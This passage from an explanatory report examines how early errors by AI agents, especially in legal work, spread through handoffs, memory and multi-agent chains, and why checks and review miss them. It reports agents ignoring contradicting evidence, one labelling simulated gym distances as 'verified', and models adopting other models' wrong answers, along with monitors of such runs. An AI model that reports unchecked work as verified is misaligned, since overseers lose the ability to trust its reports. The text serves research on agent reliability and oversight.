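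A memory that was correct in its original setting can also do harm. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. With memory switched on, it found 115 failed attempts in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. When the stored history was relevant to the task, the most common problem was that its assumptions didn't fit the new task, as with the English clause in a Californian contract.

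Legal rules also expire. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that an agent's failure to discard outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 errors examined in one task.

Correcting one document may not remove the stored error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a faulty rule shapes later runs, the system summarises those runs, and the rule enters the new summary. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive such rewriting. In experiments in *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), repairing the memory reduced later errors more than correcting the affected conversation alone, and doing both almost eliminated them.

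### Why later steps seldom reopen the question

A later step often receives only the result of an earlier one. The program that searches the injury files gets a date, and the agent that drafts the letters gets the names the search returned. Neither receives section 11 itself. Litigation can involve many such handoffs. *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026) tests its agents on *LegalWorld*, a simulated civil case with seven stages, from the first consultation to the second trial. Each stage carries results forward to the next.

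The instructions also discourage the agent from rechecking earlier work. If a lawyer tells an agent to draft letters to the people on the list, repeating the research behind the list would go beyond the task. Firms divide work between steps so that each can rely on the last, and reopening every earlier decision at every step would be slow and expensive. As a result, an early assumption may never be checked again. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes long runs that fail in this way, where each action is reasonable but the agent "neither validated nor revised" its earlier assumptions.

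Finally, a consistent file looks like confirmation. In the deed example, the sum demanded, the list of instalments and the settlement floor all agreed with the six-year period because the agent had derived them from it. They would have agreed with any other period in the same way. In terms of probability, let E be the observation that the derived figures fit the stored value. An agent that calculates correctly will produce E whether the value is right or wrong, so

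P(E | value right) / P(E | value wrong) = 1.

A ratio of 1 means the observation should not change anyone's confidence in the value. Models don't appear to discount such observations reliably. When researchers asked the model in *MemDoctor* to diagnose its own failures, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with an altered memory. After they told it the answer was wrong, it mostly blamed the step that wrote the answer, because the record cited there appeared to support it.

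Giving the later step its own evidence does not fully protect it from an earlier error. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had enough material to answer a question, with and without showing them another model's answer. Across five models and five sets of questions, the models could answer correctly alone in 2,667 cases, but answered incorrectly in 297 of these (11.1%) after seeing the other model's answer. In 77 of the 82 reversals that were checked, the model had adopted the other model's wrong answer.

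The 11.1% includes cases where the message was correct, so the risk from a wrong message is higher. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was tested on 92 database questions that the first model had got wrong. It answered 17 correctly alone but only 6 after reading the message. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference. In a sample of reasoning traces, models cited the right evidence and still followed the wrong answer. Gong and colleagues found many cases where a message rescued a model that would otherwise have failed. When the model had its own evidence, help and harm almost cancelled out on average.

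### Senior agents in RI-Bench

In the setting closest to legal work, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent at the top of a hierarchy rarely repeated its subordinates' mistakes, although the results above suggest that it often would.

The RI-Bench benchmark puts a model in a senior role and gives it material that the researchers have altered in one controlled way. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 12,392 episodes across three settings. Each model worked once with a plain prompt that stated its role and task, and once with an added list of the role's duties.

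| Setting | Failure counted | Range across models, plain prompt | All models, plain prompt | All models, duties stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court case | The ruling repeats a planted false fact as true | 0% to 7% | 3% | 3% |
| UK parliamentary inquiry | A cited claim loses both of the witness's limitations | 20% to 65% | 47% | 33% |
| Academic peer review | The final decision follows three vague reviews against the paper's real outcome | 20% to 71% | 48% | 28% |

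In the court setting, the model acted as the judge in 120 real cases. The researchers misstated one procedural fact in one side's argument, usually what the lower court had decided, and left the case record correct. The judge adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), according to labels assigned by a language model. Three human readers checked a sample of the labels. Adjusting the results to their majority view would bring the rate closer to 1%, although one reader's labels implied 13%.

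Even the models that did worst on this measure avoided the planted error in more than nine out of ten rulings, which is evidence that agents do not simply pass on whatever they receive.

However, the conditions favoured the judge. The correct record was in the same folder, and the agents typically opened every file. The prompt also required the judge to begin with the procedural history, including the lower court's holding, so most of the planted errors concerned a point that the ruling had to address. Xie and colleagues caution that the low rate doesn't show that the judge checked the record, because a model may have remembered the case from its training. They add that the result doesn't show that the judge would resist errors of legal reasoning, such as applying the wrong limitation period.

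Stating the judge's duties did not lower the adoption rate, which was already close to zero, but it raised the share of rulings that pointed out the error from 9% to 25%. Most of the other rulings gave the correct fact without mentioning counsel's mistake. Giving the correct fact is enough for a correct ruling, but it leaves the false statement unchallenged for anyone who uses the file later.

The parliamentary setting tested whether an agent keeps a claim's limitations when it reports the claim. The model chaired a committee and wrote a report from the witnesses' full submissions. Two witnesses each made a prominent claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 dropped both limitations from 20% of the claims it cited, and GLM-5.3-Flash dropped them from 65%. The human readers disagreed about what counted as dropping a limitation,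 and their rates ranged from 14% to 85%, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating an absolute rate.

The chair's duties included separating uncertain evidence from established findings. The overall loss fell from 47% to 33%. Because the longer prompt also led chairs to cite more claims, Xie and colleagues looked separately at the 723 claims cited under both prompts, where the loss fell from 46% to 33%. The improvement varied by model. The loss stayed at 20% for Claude Opus 5 and went from 60% to 61% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

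In both settings the model could read the original material, yet it omitted limitations far more often than it adopted false facts. Document length and difficulty may explain part of the difference, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Another likely reason is that a false fact conflicts with the record, while a report can omit a limitation without contradicting it. The deed error resembles an omitted limitation, because "six years" is correct under English law once the words "for a simple contract" are restored.

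The peer-review setting had two senior agents. An area chair read a paper and its reviews and made a recommendation, and a program chair then read the same material and decided. With the plain prompt, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions. When its duties included overriding recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. The same model played both roles with the same documents, so it may have reached the same view twice instead of deferring.

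Following the majority wasn't always a mistake here. Models that saw the paper without reviews disagreed with its real outcome 31% of the time, so the vague reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. Stating the duties removed those 17 points.

### When only the conclusion arrives

RI-Bench didn't test a judge who receives counsel's version without the case record, so the 2.9% figure can't be applied to that situation. The experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer, because the model that took the final action saw the handoff but not the policy behind it. In a separate comparison of ways to compress handoffs, ordinary compression led to a forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes, and heavier compression raised this to around 80%. When the researchers restored the missing details to a set of damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, so the omissions had caused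 the failures.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the court result, because the tasks differ and the model was told to treat the handoff as authoritative. Gong and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison within one experiment. An upstream message affected accuracy more when the receiving model had no evidence of its own, and this held in all 25 combinations of model and question set.

An agent that receives only a conclusion can still catch a mistake if the value is absurd or conflicts with other information in its context. A plausible but wrong figure, such as the six years in the deed example, would probably go unnoticed. The agent could also look up the law again, but with only the note "limitation period: 6", it would have to return to the contract and repeat the research.

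## How far early errors travel and how hard they become to detect

In the deed example, the agent chose the wrong limitation period at the first step and no later step corrected it. How often such an error survives depends on how often an agent starts from a wrong rule and how often every later check misses it. A common estimate of reliability on long tasks multiplies the accuracy of each step, which doesn't suit an error that all the later steps inherit.

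### Two formulas for a long run

Suppose an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The probability that it performs all n steps correctly is

P(no mistakes) = pⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step run has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 chance of containing no mistakes, so about four runs in ten would contain at least one.

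Some tasks do behave this way. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) applies the formula to language models adding long numbers. The models can make mistakes at certain carries from one column to the next. For some models, a mistake at one carry was largely unrelated to mistakes at the others, and the formula often matched the pattern of wrong answers.

The seller's letter is different, because the agent made one mistake and then performed five operations correctly on a wrong value. It isn't clear what p should be, because comparing each step's result with the correct result counts all six steps as wrong, while checking whether each step followed from its input counts only the first. Ten more correct steps would also leave the letter just as wrong, although the formula would predict a higher risk.

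A better formula starts with q, the chance that the agent adopts a wrong value. If three later checks could remove it, then

P(error reaches the end) = q × m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

Here m₁ is the chance that the first check misses the error, m₂ the chance that the second check misses an error the first missed, and m₃ the chance that the third check misses an error the first two missed.

Suppose the agent starts from a wrong rule in 5% of runs, and each of three checks, used alone, catches half of such errors. If the checks are independent, the error survives in 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625, or about 0.6%, of runs. If all three miss the same cases, the second and third checks add nothing, and the error survives in 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%, of runs. Four times as many errors get through, even though each check is as good as before. Three reviewers who each check the arithmetic in the seller's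 letter would all miss the limitation error, whereas a reviewer who compared section 5 with the deed could catch it.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) tested how errors spread through a long calculation, using a running sum in which later steps used earlier results. In one run of 64 steps, 19 results were wrong because the model lacked a stored value it needed, and 26 were wrong because they used an earlier wrong result. The model made no separate calculation mistakes. Accuracy on this task was 16.1%, and the paper predicts it would have been 36% if errors had not spread.

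*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) split MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short code, into 196 tool calls that depended on one another. In each failed run, the damage spread from a single error. Most of these errors came from losing track of the stored values or the current step, and few from arithmetic. Repeating the arithmetic and taking a majority vote could remove the arithmetic errors but not the others. Similarly, recalculating the seller's £200,000 would not correct the six years.

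Errors can also make new errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Telling the model to verify its work did not fully solve the problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the 2025 paper found that self-conditioning disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. This is encouraging for newer agents, but it concerns new mistakes and does not correct the original one. If an agent starts from a wrong six-year period, it will still drop five valid instalments even when its later reasoning is sound.

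Another partial remedy is to show the model only its most recent turns, which improved Gemma3 12B's performance in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. This works only when later steps don't need information from much earlier ones. In the deed case it could hurt, because the discarded text might include the contract.

### Tracing 95 failed runs to their origin

Wang and colleagues looked for the step where the error began in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer general questions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each full trajectory and filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it and whether any agent responded.

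In the 88 Who&When runs, the error began a median of 18% of the way through the run. The final wrong output came a median of 5.5 steps later, and at most 126 steps later. "Early" can mislead here because about two thirds of these runs were short, with a median of nine steps, and 18% of the way through nine steps is the second step.

The definition also favours early positions, because when two separate errors contributed to a failure, the earlier one counted as the main origin on the form. If two errors were placed at random, the median position of the first would be 0.29. But only 34 of the 95 runs had a second contributing error, so this can't account for the whole result.

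In 71 runs, the error first affected what the agents knew or planned, such as a list of facts or a belief about a web page. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the original errors, invented facts or results for 26%, and misreading or dropping something the agent had observed for 11%. Errors of this last kind travelled furthest in the Who&When runs, with a median of 8.5 steps to the final output, compared with 5 for inventions. There were only ten of them, but the pattern is plausible because a misread source looks like a legitimate basis for later work.

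In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error was present before the failure, and in 32 of these it was already there when the error arose. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), agents had such evidence in their input but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The deed case would belong in the larger group, since the contract was in the seller's file from the start.

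An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, but no response completely removed the error and only four removed part of it. Agents typically made a new plan that kept the false belief behind the old one. In the deed case, this would mean recalculating the claim with L still set to 6.

Every run in the sample had failed, which greatly limits what these results show. If an agent had used the evidence and fully removed the error, its run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The figures therefore describe how failures unfold. They don't show that agents ignore 88% of contradictory evidence in general, or that their repairs never work.

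### Which controls might have reached the error

For each run, Claude also judged which controls could have both observed the error and reached the place where the system stored it. Claude could name several controls but had to choose the most direct one.

| Control | How it works | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the working agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
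| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and acceptance conditions at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Environment check | Compares a belief with the outside world before the agent acts | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | Stops a run that is making no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance | Ties each stored fact to its source | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Passes the work to a person | 33% | 0 runs |
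| Tests | Compare a result with a known requirement | 21% | 8 runs |

The independent judge has the highest rating because so many runs contained unused evidence. In the deed case, a judge would have a good chance of seeing the mismatch if it read both the contract and section 5, but not if it read only the letter. Provenance came first as the most direct control, largely because of the invented facts. A rule against storing facts without a source would have excluded those, but not the "6", which came from a real statute.

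Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error. A legal agent restarted with the same search query would probably find section 5 again.

Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with these controls. The percentages are one language model's judgements about what would have happened, and an independent judge with access to the evidence might still have overlooked it. No human checked Claude's labels directly, although the step it labelled as the error's origin was within one step of the human-labelled decisive mistake in 52 of the 88 Who&When runs. The tasks were question answering and programming, and none involved legal work.

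### Errors and recoveries in 1,794 coding runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of these weaknesses by including successful runs and relying on human labels. It examines 1,184 failed and 610 successful trajectories from agents working through a computer's command line. The agents ran on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each trajectory and decided the final ones.

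The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the error that determined the eventual failure (the decisive error), the point after which they saw no successful recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one.

One agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it then wrote every page. The first warning came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

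Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign at a median of about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, but the gap varied widely, and 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. "No recovery" here means that the agent didn't recover, though another agent or a person might have.

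The most common cause of failure, in 30.7% of failed runs, was an unchecked false assumption about the task or the computer. Agents then reasoned consistently from that assumption, as the seller's agent did from the six-year period. A lack of knowledge about the subject or the tools caused 24.0% of failures. In 57.9% of decisive errors, the agent already had the information it needed.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible warnings appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one warning before it was too late in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Acting on warnings may explain some of the difference in outcomes, though easier tasks may also produce warnings that are easier to act on.

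This comparison corrects the impression left by the 95 failures by showing that an early error often does no lasting harm if something exposes it and the agent responds. A crash or failed test may expose a coding agent's error, but the seller's agent would get no such warning.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could tell from the beginning of a run, without knowing the outcome, whether the run had passed the point of no recovery. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it found only 18.2% of those runs when it knew just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the task's main requirements. For false premises, knowing the requirements raised the share it found from 15% to 32%. A monitor of the deed run would likewise need the contract and the governing rule, because the agent's behaviour would look normal.

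Some failures don't have one clear origin. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates, as a run proceeds, how likely it still is to succeed. In a coding run it classes as "erosion", the run had lost 55% of its initial value before the decisive step. The formula that assumes a single wrong start would describe that run poorly, although it still suits a single stored number such as the limitation period.

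### Altered figures in a chain of four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) planted wrong figures in a financial analysis to see what happens to a known error. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer had no access to the filings.

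The experiment used 140 questions. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one example from the paper, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst agent calculates a cost increase from the false figure, and the writer agent attributes the increase to supply problems.

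All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. To detect the altered figures in each agent's output, Singh and Pawar had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims without giving it the correct figures, and separately used a program to compare the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the number-matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
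| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

GPT-4o's detection rate was about 21 percentage points lower at the end than at the start. More than half of that decline came at the first handoff, when the analyst turned extracted figures into calculations. At the end, neither method found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewriting makes an error harder to detect. This is likely true of some errors, since a reader can look up "$71.2 billion" in a filing more easily than "significant cost pressure". But detection could also have declined because the writer left out some of the altered figures, so GPT-4o couldn't flag them.

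The paper's other main experiment suggests how large this effect could be. In a version of the chain without checks, the share of altered figures that the program could still match in the text fell from 96.8% to 60.7%. If the same thing happened in the first experiment, about 210 of the 346 figures remained at the end. GPT-4o's 50.9% would then amount to 84% of the remaining figures, which is higher than its starting rate of 72.0%. The 84% isn't a reliable estimate, because the two experiments used different models and GPT-4o may have flagged conclusions whose original figures had gone. Still, the drop from 72.0% to 50.9% can't be attributed entirely to errors becoming harder to detect.

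Other models performed differently on the first output, where the altered figures were still in their original form. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. All four found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, probably because a large change to a percentage often looks absurd. The six-year period in the deed case does not look absurd.

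### What the checks at each handoff showed

Singh and Pawar's other main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. One version had no checks, another had an end check after the last agent, and a third had a boundary check after each of the first three agents. All the checks used number matching. The researchers counted an altered figure as surviving if the program could still match it in the final report.

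| Version | Altered figures surviving | Reports with no surviving altered figure |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| End check | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| Boundary checks | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar argue that the timing of a check matters more than the method, because the boundary checks used the same tool as the end check and left far fewer errors. However, the versions also differed in what happened after a check found an error. A boundary check marked the wrong figure and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected one. No agent followed the end check, so it could only report the problem and could not reduce error survival. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is therefore probably variation between runs. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for correction.

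The quality scores support this reading. A model rated the reports' internal consistency at 4.16 out of 5 without checks, 4.44 with the end check and 3.93 with boundary checks. The end check didn't change any report, so the score evidently varies by about 0.3 for other reasons, which makes any drop caused by boundary checks hard to measure. The rating also didn't measure whether the figures were true, so a consistent report based on a false figure could score higher than one with a gap where that figure had been.

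The boundary checks also had access to reference values, which a legal team would lack. Only 1 of their 266 interventions rejected a correct figure. An agent researching a limitation period usually has no list of correct answers to compare with its notes, and if it had one, it could use the list instead of searching.

### Overlapping catches

Singh and Pawar use a product formula to predict how many errors will survive. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, so the formula multiplies the shares they missed:

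0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

This predicts that 10.6% will survive, but the measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to false negatives caused by changes in how agents wrote the numbers, such as rounding.

A simpler problem is that the checks mostly caught the same errors. Together they caught 76.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone. The remaining 23.1% escaped all three checks, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. The later two checks caught only about 6% of the errors that the first missed. In the earlier formula, m₂ and m₃ are the chances that the second and third checks miss an error that has escaped every check before them. Their product here is about 0.94, whereas Singh and Pawar's calculation effectively puts it at 0.43.

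By the third check, most of the altered figures were no longer in the text, partly because of the earlier checks, so the low result for that check is also easy to misread. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that 89.3% of the errors had become almost impossible to recover.

| Check after | Altered figures still in the text | Altered figures caught | Caught, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
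| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column divides the third column by the second, assuming that the checks flagged only figures still in the text. If so, the second check was almost as effective as the first, and the third check was weaker but still useful.

Repeating corrections seems to have helped, even though the later checks found few new errors. After the first check, 70.2% of the altered figures still appeared in the analyst's output, so the analyst often ignored the correction. The second check flagged many of them again, and the share fell to 24.6% in the writer's output. In the version without checks, it fell much less, from 92.2% to 65.9%.

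### When an error disappears without a correction

The survival measure has another weakness that matters a great deal for legal work. The program looked for altered numbers, so if the writer replaced a false cost figure with "costs rose sharply", it could count the error as gone even though the report still relied on it. This could explain part of the fall from 96.8% to 60.7% in the version with no checks. Agents may also have harmlessly left out some figures or used a correct value from elsewhere in the text, and the published rates don't separate these cases.

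The seller's letter is an extreme example. It never mentions the limitation period, so a program that searched it for "6 years" would find nothing and record no surviving error, even though the letter claims £200,000 too little. An equivalent test for legal agents would have to work out the correct claim, filter or decision and compare it with the agent's.

Singh and Pawar found that in 87 of the 266 interventions (32.7%), the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't use the corrected one. In the deed case, an agent told only that six years is wrong could similarly omit the limitation analysis and claim every instalment. That would produce the right sum here, but it would overstate the claim if any instalment were more than twelve years old.

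The experiment still gives a reason to check early. The researcher's output gave a specific figure next to the name of the item it measured, so a program could compare the figure with a reference value. The first check caught three quarters of the errors in that form. But the experiment does not show that the same check would fail at the end if it had the sources and could send the work back.

### When later agents improve the text

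In a different arrangement, later agents corrected many errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three models that wrote about ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The 500 runs used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each model received the original question and everything the earlier models had written.

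Jamshidi and colleagues split the answers into separate claims and matched each claim with the closest one in the next answer.

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| A false claim remained | 21.3% |
| A false claim became weaker or closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| The next model deleted it | 11.4% |
| A false claim became worse | 7.3% |
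| The next model wrongly changed or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were almost five times as common as amplifications. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues explain that later models removed some valid details along with the errors. A legal summary could likewise score better by leaving out a correct exception that sounded doubtful.

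Part of the improvement may also come from the order of the models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's average score is identical to the final score of the three-model chains. If Llama tends to make fewer unsupported claims, the score would fall at the third step even without any correction. A separate test with different orders suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, but the chains in which it wrote last ended at 0.326 and 0.338.

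Automated scoring adds further uncertainty because a text may mention an error to correct it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes agents that planned a trip with deliberately wrong information. An automated judge counted their reports of a teammate's mistake as new hallucinations. A number-matching program could make a similar mistake if a report cited an earlier figure of $71.2 billion as wrong.

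The results of *Hallucination Cascade* and *The Hallucination Snowball* are compatible because the agents had different information. A model that sees the question and the full text about photosynthesis can use its own knowledge to correct a false sentence. The financial writer received altered figures for a particular company and had no filing to check them against. Legal agents can be in either position, depending on whether a handoff includes the deed or only the list of five instalments.

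### Newer models

Most of these measurements come from models that are no longer the strongest. The coding study used models from 2025, and the financial chains ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Hallucination Cascade* included GPT-5.3, released in 2026, but paired it with two older models. Neither the boundary-check experiment nor the full coding study appears to have been repeated in published work with models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Errors could survive at quite different rates with those models, particularly if they follow corrections more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

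The court test by Xie and colleagues, described earlier, did use newer models. The judge had the correct record, so the low adoption rate is consistent with the explanation based on access to information. But the test didn't follow an error through a chain of calculations.

Newer models still have trouble finding where an error began in a long trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models could identify the first mistake in coding runs. On software repair tasks, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step in 26.8% of runs. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive step in about half of the runs. The models in that test had an advantage over a solicitor reading the seller's letter, because they had a record of the steps and every run they examined had failed.

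## Why review of the finished document misses the error

In the deed example, the agent's letter goes to a solicitor for approval, but the agent's note about limitation stays in the file. The solicitor can read the letter closely, check every figure against the deed and still send out a letter that omits half the debt.

### Checks the letter passes

A reviewing lawyer usually checks that the authorities exist and support the text, the figures add up, the reasoning is consistent and the drafting is sound. A language model acting as reviewer can run the same checks, and the letter passes all of them.

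| Check | Result for the seller's letter |
|---|---|
| Do the cited authorities exist? | The letter cites none |
| Do the sources support the text? | The deed confirms all five dates and amounts |
| Do the figures add up? | Five instalments of £40,000 make £200,000 |
| Is the reasoning consistent? | The list of instalments and the total agree |
| Is the drafting sound? | The letter identifies the debt and demands payment clearly |

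To find the error, the solicitor has to ask what the agent left out and under what rule. A good start would be to recount the instalments from the payment schedule in the deed. The schedule has ten and the letter has five, so the recount takes only a minute.

But the solicitor might explain the gap away. The five missing instalments are the oldest, and six years is the ordinary limitation period for an English contract, so she could easily make the same mistake as the agent and conclude that they were out of time. To recover the other £200,000, she also has to ask which section the agent applied and whether it covers a deed.

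Recounting is much harder in a large task. To check the list of old injury enquiries, for example, a reviewer would have to go back to every excluded file and work out its deadline again.

### Two sellers, one letter

Part of the problem would remain however skilled the reviewer was, because a wrong letter can read the same as a correct one. Suppose a second seller's deed has only the five instalments from 2021 to 2025. That seller is owed £200,000, so the correct letter can match the first seller's incorrect one word for word, apart from the names.

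A reviewer who sees only the letter has no way to tell the two cases apart, so

P(reviewer objects | ten instalments owed) = P(reviewer objects | five instalments owed).

A suspicious reviewer who sends back one letter in ten would catch a tenth of the wrong letters and delay a tenth of the right ones. A more experienced lawyer or a stronger model could do no better from the letter alone. To do better, a reviewer needs information from outside the letter, such as the deed, the agent's notes or a conversation with the client.

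The client may be the person most likely to catch the error. A company that has waited years for £400,000 would probably ask why the letter demands only half. But if the solicitor replies that the rest is out of time, the company has little reason to doubt it. Other clients wouldn't know that anything was missing. The employee in the unfair dismissal example may never have heard of the exception for whistleblowers.

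A reviewer who has the deed can find the error, but only if they use it. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the agents had contradicting evidence but did not act on it.

### Right answers from faulty work

A reviewer who checked every final answer against a perfect answer key would still miss a lot of bad legal work. *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark of 3,414 tasks in Chinese law, measures how much. The tasks are drawn from earlier benchmarks and recent judicial examinations; 1,872 have a fixed answer and 1,542 are open-ended.

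It sorts errors into two layers. The substantive layer covers errors in what the agent states about the law and the facts, such as an omitted exception, a wrong time limit or a real article applied to the wrong case. The procedural layer covers errors in how the agent worked, such as misreading a search result or settling on a conclusion too early. The error in the seller's case is a wrong time limit, so it belongs in the substantive layer. A judge who blamed the search query could also record a procedural error.

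For each task, the researchers prepared a checklist of possible substantive errors. A language model read the agent's whole trajectory and marked which of 27 classes of error it contained. The paper calls all of these errors hallucinations and defines "hallucination frequency" as the share of runs with at least one.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a framework, the program that organises the agent's work. The ReAct framework alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. Plan-and-Execute writes a plan and then follows it. LawThinker, by Yang and colleagues, checks retrieved law in a separate stage. LRAS is a family of models trained for legal search.

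| Framework | Runs with any error | Runs with a substantive error | Runs with a procedural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 89% to 96% | 88% to 94% | 60% to 82% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 90% to 95% | 88% to 92% | 64% to 86% |
| LawThinker | 91% to 99% | 88% to 94% | 46% to 93% |
| LRAS | 91% to 92% | 91% to 92% | 58% to 61% |

Reducing procedural errors did not necessarily reduce substantive ones. GPT-5.4 made procedural errors in 60% of its runs with ReAct and 46% with LawThinker, but it made substantive errors in 90% of runs with each.

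These are not everyday error rates, because the researchers selected the closed questions for difficulty. They kept a question only if six models each failed it in all four attempts. Several of the six were small models, such as Gemma3-4B, and a stronger agent could still answer some of the questions. Open-ended tasks did not have to pass this test.

The result that matters most for reviewers concerns the closed questions that agents answered correctly. The researchers calculated

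P(at least one substantive error in the run | correct answer),

which averaged 68% across the 18 systems and ranged from 61% to 78%. The same measure for procedural errors averaged 37%, with a much wider range of 7% to 85%. A reviewer who checked only whether the answers were right would have passed all of these runs.

There are two reasons to think 68% is too high for ordinary work. First, on questions this hard, a larger share of the right answers may be lucky guesses. Second, the measure is sensitive to false alarms, because a run counts as containing an error if the judging model marks just one of the 19 substantive classes. If all 19 applied and the model wrongly marked each of them 5% of the time, independently, then 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62% of flawless runs would appear to contain an error. Three qualified lawyers checked a sample of the model's decisions, and its agreement with them was 86.9%,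 which is respectable but leaves room for a 5% false-alarm rate.

False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole 68%. Depending on the system, the average run contained between 26% and 36% of the substantive error classes that applied to its task, which amounts to several errors rather than one. But that average includes runs with wrong answers, so it can't confirm the 68%. The 68% also isn't the share of errors a reviewer would miss, since some of them may have appeared in the final text.

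Errors also tended to occur together, as measured by lift, which is P(t | s) / P(t) for errors s and t. A lift of 1 means that one error makes the other no more or less likely. Wrong time limits and wrong routes of appeal or review had a lift of 2.82, so a run with one was nearly three times as likely as the average run to have the other. A lawyer who spots a wrong appeal route in a draft therefore has good reason to look up its time limits too, but the seller's letter contains no such clue.

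### How well readers catch mistakes

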